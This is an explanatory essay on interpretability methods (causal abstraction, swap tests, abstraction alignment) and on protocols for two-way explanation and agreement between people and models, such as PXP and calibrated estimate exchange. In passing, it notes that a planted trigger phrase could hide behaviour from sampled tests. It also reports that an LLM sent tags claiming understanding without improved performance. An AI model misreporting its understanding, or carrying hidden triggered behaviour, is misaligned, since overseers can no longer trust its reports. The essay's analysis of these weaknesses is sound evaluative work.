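The requirement also allows a precise definition of leakage. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines a *fibre* as all the low-level values that translate to the same value of a concept. If "narrowed" covers every score above 0.5, then 0.91 and 0.93 belong to the same fibre, and replacing one with the other must not change the diagnosis. If it does, the score carries information beyond its concept, which is leakage.

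### Can any network match any algorithm?

Trained networks rarely store each concept in its own neurons. Geiger and others studied a network that had learned to check whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, either both matching or both differing. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. They found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps.

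The algorithm did fit once the researchers rotated the axes of a layer, so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes this method. A program searches for the rotation under which swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts, without changing the network itself. To make a swap, they convert the layer's values into the new coordinates, exchange the relevant ones and convert back.

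Once researchers allow rotations, they need a reason not to allow more complicated translations. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit in which one part compares the first pair and another computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. Someone who knows that the first pair matches and that the final answer is yes can infer that the second pair matches too. If a translation includes this inference, the circuit counts as running the three-comparison algorithm, even though no part of it compares the second pair.

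Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this happens very generally. With no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under these conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text;
- every layer preserves enough information to identify the input;
- some activity in every layer can produce each possible output;
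- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in order.

The reason is easiest to see from the second condition. If a layer still identifies the input, a sufficiently powerful translation can recover it, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and encode the result as activity that leads to the required output. The network then appears to match the algorithm, although the translation did the computation.

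Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not perform the task at all. On the pair-comparison task, a flexible translation matched an untrained network to the algorithm in over 80% of swaps, where guessing would give 50%. They then tested Pythia language models on completing sentences about one person giving something to another, where the model had to name the recipient. Untrained models of every size matched the algorithm for this task in 100% of swaps, although the text they produce is no better than random. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training.

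A swap test that allows any translation is therefore not sound in the prover-verifier sense, because a prover can choose a translation that makes a false account of the network pass.

The theorem does not hold if only rotations and other linear translations are allowed. The experiments give some support for this restriction. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, while the most flexible translation was nearly perfect from the start. But linear translations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they may also solve part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues say they favour linear translations by intuition but cannot justify this formally. Other researchers have found small networks that store information in ways no linear translation captures, and the restriction would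 rule out a correct account of these networks.

Geiger and colleagues reply differently. They accept the theorem and agree that, in a minimal sense, every such network runs every such algorithm, because the translation gives a person control over the output. But they deny that every match is a good explanation, because they think an explanation should also predict what the network will do in new circumstances. For example, if a network compares prices by a general method, the same account should hold when the prices are in Turkish lira. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which linear translations helped predict a model's behaviour on variations of this kind.

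One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The flexible translation failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared during the search for a translation. It had learned something about particular names rather than a general method. But success on new inputs supports an account only for the kind of inputs tested, and a translation that handles new names might still fail on longer sentences.

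Anyone who relies on such an account can settle on the translation before testing it on fresh inputs that resemble the cases they care about. They can also repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy matches the account equally well, the match is weak evidence of what training produced.

Research in 2026 has mostly kept to linear translations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses one to argue that Llama, Meta's language model, reasons about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition. The translation picks out a few directions in the model's activity and leaves the model unchanged. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses linear maps, and limits how much they can amplify a signal. It notes that even a correct pairing of network and description may have several valid alignments, so two researchers could locate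 the same concept in different parts of the network.

Engineers can remove much of this freedom by choosing the alignment before training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that trains the network on the swaps, so that the chosen parts behave like the variables of a chosen algorithm. A prover then cannot search for a convenient translation after training. The method requires someone to know a suitable algorithm in advance, as Shapiro's masters did for their ending, but nobody knows such an algorithm for many diagnostic tasks.

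### Concepts that have no name

Every layer described so far uses concepts that people already had, but the ideas that four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero had no names. In a 2025 paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed that people and machines should coin words for such concepts. A useful new word would apply in many situations and still convey something precise.

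One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary to stand for a concept. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training on examples of that concept adjusts only the new word's numbers. In the first demonstrations, one new word let researchers control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

These examples teach the machine a concept that people already have. In a later paper, Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord tried the opposite direction and asked a model to explain in English what a new word meant to it. They checked the explanations by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some passed. They also found what they called machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that look unrelated to the concept but have the same effect on the model.

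Machine-only synonyms show a weakness in the check. An explanation that produces the right behaviour in a model could still mislead a person, because the model may respond to an association that no human reader would make. Testing whether people have learned the concept requires human participants, who would read the explanation and then predict the model's behaviour or pick out new examples of the concept.

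### Comparing a model's categories with people's

Many fields already have an agreed hierarchy of concepts. Biologists classify species, and hospitals use an international classification of diseases. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) uses such hierarchies to judge a model's mistakes.

Their method assumes that a model confuses the things it treats as similar. It takes the probability that the model gives to each possible answer and adds these probabilities up through the hierarchy, so that the probability of "tree" is the sum for oak, maple and all the other trees. It then measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears at the higher level, with uncertainty defined as

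H = −Σ v log v

where v is the probability of each concept on a level.

For each of three images, an image classifier split its probability roughly 60/20/20 among three answers, which is about 1.37 bits of uncertainty. For the first image, all three answers were species of tree, so the uncertainty falls to zero when they are grouped one level up, under "tree". For another image, the three answers belonged to three unrelated categories, including large plant-eating animals and fruit and vegetables, so the uncertainty stays at 1.37 bits one level up. A person who saw only the top answer and its 60% score could not tell these cases apart.

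For the remaining image, the model's prediction was split between shark, whale and dolphin. The hierarchy groups sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals, so much of this confusion counts as serious. But the three animals look much alike in a picture 32 pixels wide, and grouping them is reasonable if the task is to recognise things by sight. The measure shows that the model's groupings differ from the hierarchy's, and a person has to decide which suits the purpose.

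The classifier was right on 67.7% of the test images. Nearly half of its decisions involved a single answer or a single higher-level category, but these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Half of its mistakes came from images where the decision involved at least four unrelated concepts, so a reviewer with limited time could start with those images.

The same sums could change what a model reports. When the researchers asked older language models for a person's profession, the models often spread their probability over many specific jobs and ranked a wrong one highest. One model gave a composer's profession as photographer, though nearly all of its probability was on kinds of artist. A language-model expert in the study suggested that a model should give the most specific answer that passes a set level of confidence. Here the answer would be "artist", which is correct. The answer's level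 of abstraction would then indicate the model's confidence. The study did not test this rule, which would depend on the model's probabilities being well calibrated.

Boggust and colleagues also compared a widely used set of hospital records with the World Health Organization's official disease classification. Four specialists in medical coding found places where the labels in the records did not follow the organization's rules. They also found known faults in the classification, some of which the organization has since corrected. A model trained on those records could differ from the classification because it had accurately learned how coders work in practice.

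The method examines only a model's outputs, so it cannot show why a classifier confuses oaks with maples. The classifier may have a concept of trees, or it may have learned that both are green and fill the frame. A swap test could distinguish these explanations if researchers could find the right part of the network. However, adding up probabilities requires only access to a model's probabilities and an agreed hierarchy, and the result does not depend on choosing a translation.

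### What the summary leaves out

Every abstraction layer discards detail, and a particular decision may depend on some of it. Shapiro's trees show whether White can win, but not how many moves it will take or which move to play first. The experts chose to leave this out, and a player who needs a move can see immediately that the trees don't provide one.

Omissions that a reader can't see are more dangerous. In a simpler ending, king and pawn against king, one of Shapiro's trees uses 17 nodes to decide whether the pawn can run straight to promotion. Shapiro found that dropping two questions about special cases would reduce the tree to 13 nodes and leave it correct for 99.998% of the 83,622 positions, or all but about two. He thought such exceptions might be worth accepting in harder problems. They surely are for a student of chess, but an opponent who knew the shorter rule could steer for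 those positions, and soundness requires a guarantee against such an opponent.

Leaving out a question can also make the explanation worse even when the verdict is correct. Shapiro's experts supplied the question "Is White in checkmate?" for the top tree of the harder ending, but ID3 left it out because other questions already gave the right verdict in those positions. The program's reason for classifying one checkmate as not won was therefore that the white king was in the pawn's way, and its reason for another was that the king was in check. These explanations were faithful to how the program reached its verdicts, but a player would say they missed the main reason, which was that White was in checkmate.

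Causal abstraction explicitly allows some parts of the network to correspond to no concept in the description. Swap tests show that the description predicts the output without those parts, but only for the inputs tested. If 1,000 random swaps all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical tests for these claims that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops testing. Even so, random sampling can easily miss a rare input that activates an otherwise unused part of the network, such as a phrase that someone has planted to trigger hidden behaviour.

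Shapiro's system could show the detail behind its verdict on any position by printing, in English, the chain of answers that led to it. He used these printouts to trace the last 15 errors to the trees that caused them. But he knew which 15 positions to look up only because the complete table had given a different answer for each.

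## Tagged messages: a protocol that tests whether each side understands the other

In 2020 researchers built a program that diagnoses Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Neural networks estimate how likely the patient is to have each of several conditions, and a decision tree uses those estimates to reach a verdict. The program explains the verdict by listing the findings that determined the path through the tree. For one patient the verdict was "not Covid", and the explanation was that an enlarged heart was likely, while air-space opacity (cloudy patches in the lungs), emphysema, a collapsed lung and fibrosis were unlikely. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation did not mention an opacity in the upper lobe of the right lung, which was consistent with Covid.

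The radiologist could find this fault because the program's abstraction layer used concepts that radiologists use. But the program could not receive the objection, so it would presumably have made the same mistake on the next similar image.

*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) argues that explainable AI is wrong to aim only for the machine to explain itself to a person. It compares the result to a car that shows its speed in furlongs per fortnight and does nothing when the driver brakes. People also know things that machines need. In one example, a machine has to predict which of two kinds a point on a plane belongs to, and the points look random. Once a geographer supplies a world map, the machine can work out that all the points of one kind are port cities, and it then predicts perfectly. The paper concludes that designers should aim for repeated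 exchanges in which each side can use what the other sends.

Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, define PXP, a protocol for testing whether two agents understand each other. Each agent can be a person or a program, and they discuss one case at a time. Each message contains the sender's verdict, an explanation, and a tag that shows how the sender's view compares with the one it just received. An observer can then judge from the tags alone whether each agent could use the other's messages.

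### Six axioms

Baskar and colleagues begin with conditions under which it is reasonable to infer that a recipient understood an explanation. An explanation is intelligible to its recipient if any of these holds:

- **Confirmation:** the recipient ratifies it.
- **Refutability:** the recipient refutes it.
- **Performance:** the recipient performs better because of it.

Each of the three conditions gives one axiom for a person who receives a machine's explanation and one for a machine that receives a person's, for a total of six.

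The axioms support an inference in one direction only, so they imply nothing about whether a radiologist who ignores an explanation has understood it. The inference also applies only to a particular recipient. A second radiologist refuted different explanations when Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the X-ray assessment. Machines also differ as recipients. In tests on 73 datasets about molecules, chemists' knowledge of molecular structure improved the predictions of one type of neural network on 71 datasets and those of another type on 63.

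The performance axiom comes closest to Michie's strictest grade of machine learning, in which the machine's explanation makes its user better at the task. It is also the hardest to apply, because a person may improve for other reasons, such as practice.

### How an agent chooses a tag

Each agent has a hypothesis, which is its current way of reaching verdicts, and a record of what it has received and from whom. It also has five functions:

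- PREDICT gives the agent's verdict on a case.
- EXPLAIN gives its reason for that verdict.
- LEARN takes the record, including the latest message, and produces a hypothesis, which may be the same as before.
- MATCH decides whether two verdicts are the same for practical purposes.
- AGREE decides whether two explanations agree.

Baskar and colleagues do not specify how these functions work. For two programs that reason with logical rules, EXPLAIN can return the rule that produced the verdict, and AGREE can test whether two rules are logically equivalent. No comparable test exists for explanations in ordinary language.

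On receiving a message, an agent compares it with its own view:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts match** | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| **Verdicts differ** | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

When the two sides agree on one thing but not the other, the agent runs LEARN before it replies. Write *y* and *e* for the verdict and explanation it received, and *y′* and *e′* for its own after learning. It sends REVISE if

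MATCH(*y′*, *y*) and AGREE(*e′*, *e*)

are both true, and REFUTE otherwise. A REVISE therefore means that the sender has come round to the other side's view completely. Two more tags, INIT and TERM, open and close a session.

Suppose that a machine and a radiologist both think a patient has Covid, but for different reasons. A session could go as follows:

1. The machine sends INIT with the verdict "Covid", and gives likely fibrosis as its reason.
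2. The radiologist accepts the verdict but bases it on an opacity in the right lung. Nothing in the machine's message changes the radiologist's mind, so the reply is REFUTE, with "Covid" and the opacity.
3. The machine adds this reply to its record and runs LEARN. Its new hypothesis also gives "Covid" because of the opacity, so it sends REVISE.
4. The radiologist finds that the verdicts match and the explanations agree, and sends RATIFY.
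5. The machine sends TERM.

If LEARN had not changed the machine's view, the machine would have replied REFUTE in step 3, and the two sides could have kept refuting each other.

### When a session counts as intelligible

A session is *one-way intelligible* for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is *two-way intelligible* if it is one-way intelligible for both agents. The session above is two-way intelligible because the radiologist sent a RATIFY and the machine sent a REVISE.

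Baskar and colleagues illustrate the definitions with five imaginary machines. In each case the machine opens the session and a person replies:

| Machine | Tags after the opening message | Intelligible for |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky (right verdict, meaningless explanation) | Person: REFUTE | Neither |
| Obdurate (never revises) | Both: REFUTE, repeatedly | Neither |
| Compliant (adopts the person's view) | Person: REFUTE; machine: REVISE; person: RATIFY | Both |
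| Helpful (changes the person's view) | Person: REVISE; machine: RATIFY | Both |
| Incomprehensible | Person: REJECT | Neither |

Under definitions modelled on Michie's grades, a system is *strongly intelligible* for a person if every session with it is one-way intelligible for that person. It is *ultra-strongly intelligible* if the person also sends at least one REVISE, which would mean the machine had taught them something.

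The definition of a session seems to conflict with the axioms, which treat a refutation as a sign of understanding, because a refutation is not enough to make a session intelligible. This affects how the results of the X-ray study are counted. The radiologist thought that the program's verdict was right for 21 of the 30 images, wrong for five and uncertain for four, although the developers had reported an accuracy of over 99%. The explanation was sufficient for 17 images and incomplete or incorrect for 13. In 2022, Srinivasan and colleagues counted the 13 faulty explanations as intelligible and drew no conclusion about the other 17. Under the session definition, only those 17 are intelligible to the radiologist.

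Baskar and colleagues defend the change with the example of a mathematical proof. Someone who responds to a proof with REFUTE and ends the session may have found a mistake or may have been unable to follow the proof. The tag is the same in both cases, so Baskar and colleagues require evidence beyond a REFUTE. They prove that every intelligible session is covered by an axiom, but not the converse, so this requirement does not contradict the axioms.

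The defence is reasonable for someone who sees only the tags, but it leaves out the study's best evidence of understanding. The radiologist named a specific opacity and its location, which would be hard to do without understanding the explanation, whereas anyone can send RATIFY. An observer who also read the messages could easily tell an informed refutation from a confused one.

REJECT has the same weakness. The protocol requires someone who disagrees with both the verdict and the explanation to send REJECT, however well they understood them. Baskar and colleagues avoid this in the X-ray study by tagging all five incomplete explanations REFUTE, including three that came with a verdict the radiologist thought wrong. A strict reading of the table would make those three REJECT.

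### What the proofs establish

Baskar and colleagues prove that sessions end and that the session definition fits the axioms. Both proofs assume that the agents are *compatible*, meaning that they give the same answer whenever they compare the same pair of verdicts or explanations. For example, if the machine's AGREE function returns true for its explanation and the radiologist's, the radiologist must also judge that the two agree.

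Compatibility greatly reduces what can happen in a session. If one agent sends REVISE, its new view agrees with the other's by its own standard, and so by the other's standard as well. The other agent can then only ratify or close the session. Similar reasoning shows that only RATIFY or TERM can follow RATIFY, and only REJECT or TERM can follow REJECT. The remaining risk is that the agents repeat the same tag forever. A version named PXP(*k*) lets each kind of repetition happen at most *k* times, which limits a session to

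3*k* + 5 messages

The longest route without repetition has five messages (INIT, REFUTE, REVISE, RATIFY and TERM). The agents can repeat three steps on this route up to *k* times each: refuting the explanation, refuting the verdict and ratifying.

The same reasoning rules out some of the paper's own examples. In one, a security expert uses ACUITY, a program that helps experts explain cyber-attacks. The expert could refute an explanation and then refute the program's revision, which cannot happen between compatible agents that follow the rules. Either the two sides had different standards, or the program's change was not a full agreement and should not have counted as a REVISE. People who work with real systems will probably refute revisions often, and the guarantee that sessions end does not cover those sessions.

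The other proof shows that if a session is one-way intelligible for an agent, one of the axioms applies to that agent. This is immediate for RATIFY, because ratifying an explanation is what the confirmation axiom describes. For REVISE, the proof has to show that the agent's performance improved, and it does so by assuming that an agent always improves when it changes its view to agree with the other side. That assumption is fair if the other side is right, but if a machine persuades a radiologist to accept a wrong diagnosis, the radiologist's performance gets worse. Someone checking a machine's diagnosis does not yet know whether the machine is right.

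### A pathologist and 950 rules

The best practical evidence for this kind of exchange comes from PEIRS, a program described in 1993, before PXP. It interpreted chemical test results for a pathology laboratory and showed the pathologist each interpretation with the rules that produced it. If the pathologist disagreed, they gave a correction, and the program changed its rules to fit. In PXP's terms, the pathologist sent REFUTE, the program sent REVISE, and the pathologist sent RATIFY.

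Baskar and colleagues report that PEIRS grew from about 200 rules to 950 in about 120 working days, or about six new rules a day. The pathologist who supplied the rules had no programming experience. The program gave the right interpretation for the right reasons about 92% of the time and handled around 500 reports a day. By 2013 a commercial successor had about 3,000 rules and had interpreted reports for about seven million patients. It remained in use until October 2022.

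The pathologist could check a report by reading only the few rules, out of 950, that applied to it. The work of checking a conclusion depended on the length of one chain of rules rather than the size of the program. This addresses the problem of unreadable detail, but only if each chain is short and the person can judge it.

Srinivasan and colleagues also point out limits of PEIRS. It could not form hypotheses, so the pathologist could not learn anything new from it. Its vocabulary was largely fixed at the start, and if two cases with different diagnoses looked identical in that vocabulary, no rule could separate them. It also had to accept every correction. Sessions that included a correction were two-way intelligible by the definition, but only PEIRS ever revised its conclusions.

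### Language models under the protocol

*Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, by Harshvardhan Mestha and colleagues, describes the first implementation of PXP. The experiments in its October 2025 version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now several generations old. In one task, the model diagnosed and wrote reports on 20 X-rays, each showing one of five conditions. In the other, it proposed and explained a way to synthesise each of 20 drug molecules. The model always sent the first message, and a session could have at most ten messages.

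In the X-ray sessions, a fixed database of experts' diagnoses and reports stood in for a human radiologist, and another language model judged whether two reports were consistent. In the main drug sessions, a chemist among the paper's authors supplied the replies. Two chemists with different levels of training then each worked through 20 molecules under looser conditions.

| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays (database) | Drugs (author) | Drugs (chemist 1) | Drugs (chemist 2) |
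|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for the machine | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

The X-ray figures are medians of five runs, and the others come from single runs. With only 20 sessions, 18 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 99%.

Mestha and colleagues apply "strong" and "ultra-strong" to single sessions. A session is strong for one side if that side replies only with RATIFY or REVISE, and ultra-strong if at least one of those replies is REVISE. The original definition requires every session to be one-way intelligible for the person. Under that definition, the model would not have been strongly intelligible in any of the four columns.

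The zeros in the third row mean different things. In the X-ray sessions, the result had to be zero because a fixed database cannot revise its view. The chemists could have revised theirs, but a single REFUTE disqualifies a session, so their zeros don't prove that no chemist ever learned anything from the model. They do show that no chemist accepted a correction without also disputing something. In every session that was strong for the human side, both parties ratified the model's first answer. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that the model could respond to corrections, but they include no clear case in which it taught a person.

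The high rates of two-way intelligibility are less impressive than they look, because each reply from the human side includes that side's own answer. A model that failed the first time can succeed by repeating that answer. In the controlled sessions, the researchers guarded against this by letting the model revise only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved. They dropped this check in the sessions with the two chemists, and found that the model could then send tags implying it had understood the chemist even when its performance had not improved.

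The software's tagging rules are also looser than PXP's. It tags a reply REVISE if the two sides still disagree but the sender has changed its answer in any way, whereas PXP requires the new answer to agree with the other side's. If a model names the right disease but replaces one mistaken report with another, its reply would be tagged REVISE, which counts towards intelligibility for the machine. The software also doesn't use REJECT until the session reaches a minimum length.

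The chemist with less chemistry training had 19 intelligible sessions, and the other had 17. Mestha and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, because the model can propose very different plans for the same molecule.

A newer model would probably give more correct answers at the start, which would increase the number of immediate ratifications. That would raise the scores for two-way and strong intelligibility without showing that either side understood more. Researchers could test understanding better by giving the chemists new molecules afterwards and comparing their results with those of a self-study group, as in the tests of Michie's strictest grade.

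### When do two explanations agree?

PXP depends on AGREE, which is hard to define, as the opening X-ray shows. The program estimated the probability of opacity for the whole image, while the radiologist described an opacity in a particular lobe. The program may have missed the opacity, in which case the two sides disagree about the patient. Or it may have detected something there that was too small to raise the estimate for the whole image, and the disagreement is then partly about how to describe the patient. AGREE has to return yes or no without determining which of these happened.

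Psychologists who study conversation call the knowledge and beliefs that speakers share their *common ground*. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) give the example of Alan, who says "my dogs" when he means his feet. The ordinary meaning of "dogs" does not help his listener, Barbara, and the two have to reach a mutual belief that he is talking about his feet. Clark and Brennan call the process of keeping common ground up to date during a conversation *grounding*. According to *Understanding Is a Process* (2022), a piece of information becomes common ground only when the speaker and the listener have both shown that they accept what the speaker meant and that the listener has understood it.

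Enrico Coiera, one of PXP's designers, had brought these ideas into medicine two decades earlier. Much of the information in a hospital passes through conversation, and communication errors injure and kill patients. His model predicts that parties who keep dealing with each other settle over time on an optimal amount of common ground. Even changing a message's format can alter what it conveys. Chapter 4 of Coiera's textbook cites a comparison in which people decided correctly 82% of the time when they saw the data as icons, 68% with tables, and 56% with pie charts or bar graphs. An AGREE function that compared only the underlying numbers would treat all these displays as the same explanation.

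Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that PXP assumes common ground, which Coiera's work treats as something people have to build. They suggest that agents could establish it in a phase before a session, but they do not describe that phase. The phase would probably have to start from something the two sides already shared. *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems* (2025) reviews systems in which agents learn to understand each other, and finds that the agents need some shared understanding to begin with. Some start with a set of objects that both can refer to, and others with similar senses or a good command of English.

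People usually build common ground by asking what the other person means, but PXP gives them little opportunity to do this. Baskar and colleagues compared PXP with an earlier model of explanatory dialogue based on transcripts of conversations. They found a counterpart in PXP for every path through that model except those in which the explainer answers a question with another question. They attribute the gap to AGREE and MATCH, which return only yes or no. An agent can't reply that it doesn't know whether two explanations agree. For example, the radiologist could not ask the program whether "low" applied to the whole lung, though that question might have settled the matter in one message.

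Other protocols have the same gap. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 18 protocols for AI agents and found that most deliver and format messages well but offer little support for clarifying what a message means. If a message requests a flight to Springfield, for example, most of these protocols deliver it correctly but give the receiving agent no standard way to ask which Springfield, as a human travel agent would. Systems in the 1990s attached tags with formal meanings to messages, as PXP does, but they relied on vocabularies written by hand, which proved too rigid for wide use. İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) argue that many coordination failures between language models, or between models and people, arise because designers treat language mainly as a way to give instructions and report results. They want designers to return to ideas from earlier research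 on dialogue, such as grounding and repair.

Language models make it easy to write an AGREE function. Mestha and colleagues did so by asking a model whether two reports were consistent. The results then depend on how strict the model is. A lenient model would produce more ratifications and a strict one more refutations, even if neither side's understanding changed. Researchers could check the model's judgments by asking several radiologists to compare the same pairs of reports. If the radiologists often disagreed, there would be no single standard for evaluating the model.

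Observers can also assess common ground by how well people and machines work together. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a person and a model a joint task that they can solve only through repeated dialogue, clarification and repair. It measures, among other things, whether they learn and communicate more efficiently. Its first results cover only OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Protocols in which the two sides exchange only numerical estimates avoid most of the difficulty, because the gap between two numbers is easy to measure.

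### Agreement between two parties who are wrong

Suppose two agents have MATCH and AGREE functions that always return yes. The agents are compatible because they give the same answer to every comparison. Their sessions consist only of ratifications, so every session in which both reply is two-way intelligible, and strongly so by the single-session definition. This holds even if one agent's verdict is "Covid" and the other's is "not Covid".

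A tired radiologist who ratifies an explanation without reading it sends the same tag as one who reads it and agrees. The developers in the study by He and colleagues who approved AI-written code without comment may have been doing something similar. A hospital could test for this by inserting a few explanations it knows are wrong and counting how many the radiologist ratifies.

A REVISE is better evidence of understanding than a RATIFY if the agent then does better on new cases. A REFUTE can also be better evidence if it comes with a specific and correct objection. In both cases, the evidence comes from what accompanies or follows the tag.

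PXP has no soundness guarantee, because nothing in it limits how often two agents ratify a false claim. Its one theorem connecting agreement with truth involves an *oracle*, a source that the protocol treats as infallible, such as a definitive laboratory test. If either agent has received the oracle's verdict on a case, and the two then reach a consensus, both will agree with the oracle, because PXP requires an agent with a verdict to keep all its later hypotheses consistent with it. Two agents could therefore divide the testing, with each consulting the oracle on half of the cases.

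The theorem also requires MATCH to be transitive: if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* must match *c*. This fails for measurements with a tolerance. If two estimates of a tumour's width match when they are within 5 mm of each other, 20 mm matches 24 mm and 24 mm matches 28 mm, but 20 mm does not match 28 mm. One agent could therefore agree with the oracle, and a second agent with the first, while the second agent's estimate was still too far from the truth. Even where the theorem holds, it covers only the verdict, because the oracle gives no explanation for the agents to compare with their own.

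When nobody has tested a diagnosis, neither side has an oracle's verdict and the theorem does not apply. A machine produces the same sequence (INIT, REVISE, RATIFY, TERM) whether it corrects a radiologist's mistake or talks the radiologist out of a correct diagnosis.

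## Agreement protocols: exchanging estimates instead of reasons

A doctor and a diagnostic model can exchange probability estimates instead of explanations. For example, the model estimates a patient's chance of pneumonia at 30%, the doctor replies with 60%, the model revises its estimate in response, and they continue until the two estimates are close. They can check agreement by subtracting one probability from the other, whereas PXP needs someone to judge whether two explanations agree.

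Exchanging estimates is worthwhile because the person and the computer have different evidence. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has learned from far more patients than a doctor ever sees, and a doctor who notices things that are hard to enter in a record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The paper's proposal builds on an older result in game theory about what people can learn from each other's estimates alone.

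### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people with the same *prior*, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to everything before seeing any evidence. Each then sees different evidence and updates correctly. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

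Suppose Alice and Bob regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. Alice gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Bob gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

In a harder version, Alice and Bob each make several tosses, and neither knows how many the other made. Three heads and a tail also lead to an estimate of 2/3, so they can no longer work out each other's evidence from a single estimate. They may have to announce and revise their estimates several times, but the theorem implies that they will continue until the estimates are equal.

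Another of Aumann's examples shows how a repeated figure can carry information. Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that the true state is either 1 or 4, out of four equally likely states numbered 1 to 4. Alice can tell only whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Bob can tell only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure without being told, yet they disagree because the figures are not common knowledge. Bob can't rule out state 3, in which Alice would not know his figure.

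Alice and Bob can resolve the disagreement by announcing their estimates in turn. Bob announces 1/3. Alice learns nothing new from this, but it is now common knowledge that the state is not 4. Alice then announces 1/2. In state 3 she would have announced 0, so Bob can rule out state 3 and also move to 1/2.

Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long such a conversation might take. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that it could be absurdly long, and proved that it is fairly short. Two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

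1/(ε²δ) messages

This number does not depend on how much either person knows. They can also announce only whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an onlooker would expect from the conversation so far. The number of messages then has the same asymptotic order, though Aaronson's proof allows about 3,000 times as many.

Real arguments don't go like this, as Aaronson acknowledges. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice answers that it is 90%. If both are perfect reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect her answer to raise Bob's estimate to 90% on average. Few people expect that when they argue. Imitating perfect reasoning also takes a lot of computing time. The time for Aaronson's method grows exponentially with 1/(ε⁶δ³), and that quantity is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1.

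### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

Collina and colleagues dropped both the common prior and the perfect reasoning. They assume instead that the two parties discuss many cases, learn the true outcome after each one, and satisfy *conversation calibration*. An ordinary calibrated forecaster is right about 60% of the time when giving a probability of 60%. A conversation-calibrated one is still right 60% of the time when somebody sorts those cases by what the other party had just said. For a yes-or-no outcome, the condition is

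Pr(outcome is yes | pₖ, pₖ₋₁) = pₖ

where pₖ is the estimate in message *k* and pₖ₋₁ is the other party's estimate in the message before.

A doctor can be calibrated without meeting this condition. Suppose the doctor gives each of 200 patients a 60% probability of being ill, and 120 of them turn out to be ill. The model had given 30% for half of these patients, of whom 40 were ill, and 90% for the other half, of whom 80 were ill. The doctor failed to use information in the model's figures, and should have replied 40% for the first group and 80% for the second.

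The condition is much easier to meet than the standard for a perfect reasoner, because it requires calibration given only the latest exchange rather than the entire conversation. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever the other party is.

The proof that the two parties must soon agree relies on squared error, the square of the gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well). Take 100 patients for whom the model said 30% and the doctor replied 60%. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, 60 of them are ill. The total squared errors are then:

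- model: 60 × 0.7² + 40 × 0.3² = 33
- doctor: 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² = 24

The doctor's reply lowers the average error by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between the two estimates, and the same rule holds for any gap. If a reply differs from the previous estimate by at least ε in at least a share δ of all cases, the average error over all cases falls by at least ε²δ. Since the average error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such replies. Collina and colleagues therefore recover Aaronson's bound from a much weaker assumption, and the final estimates are at least as accurate as either party's first estimates.

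The parties can also exchange recommended actions, such as treatments or further tests. They agree when each considers the other's recommendation at most ε worse than their own, with the value of an action measured from 0 to 1. The calibration condition now applies to cases grouped by the two latest recommendations. Each lasting disagreement raises the average value of the recommended action by about εδ, so the limit is 1/(εδ) messages.

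### A thousand messages about one patient

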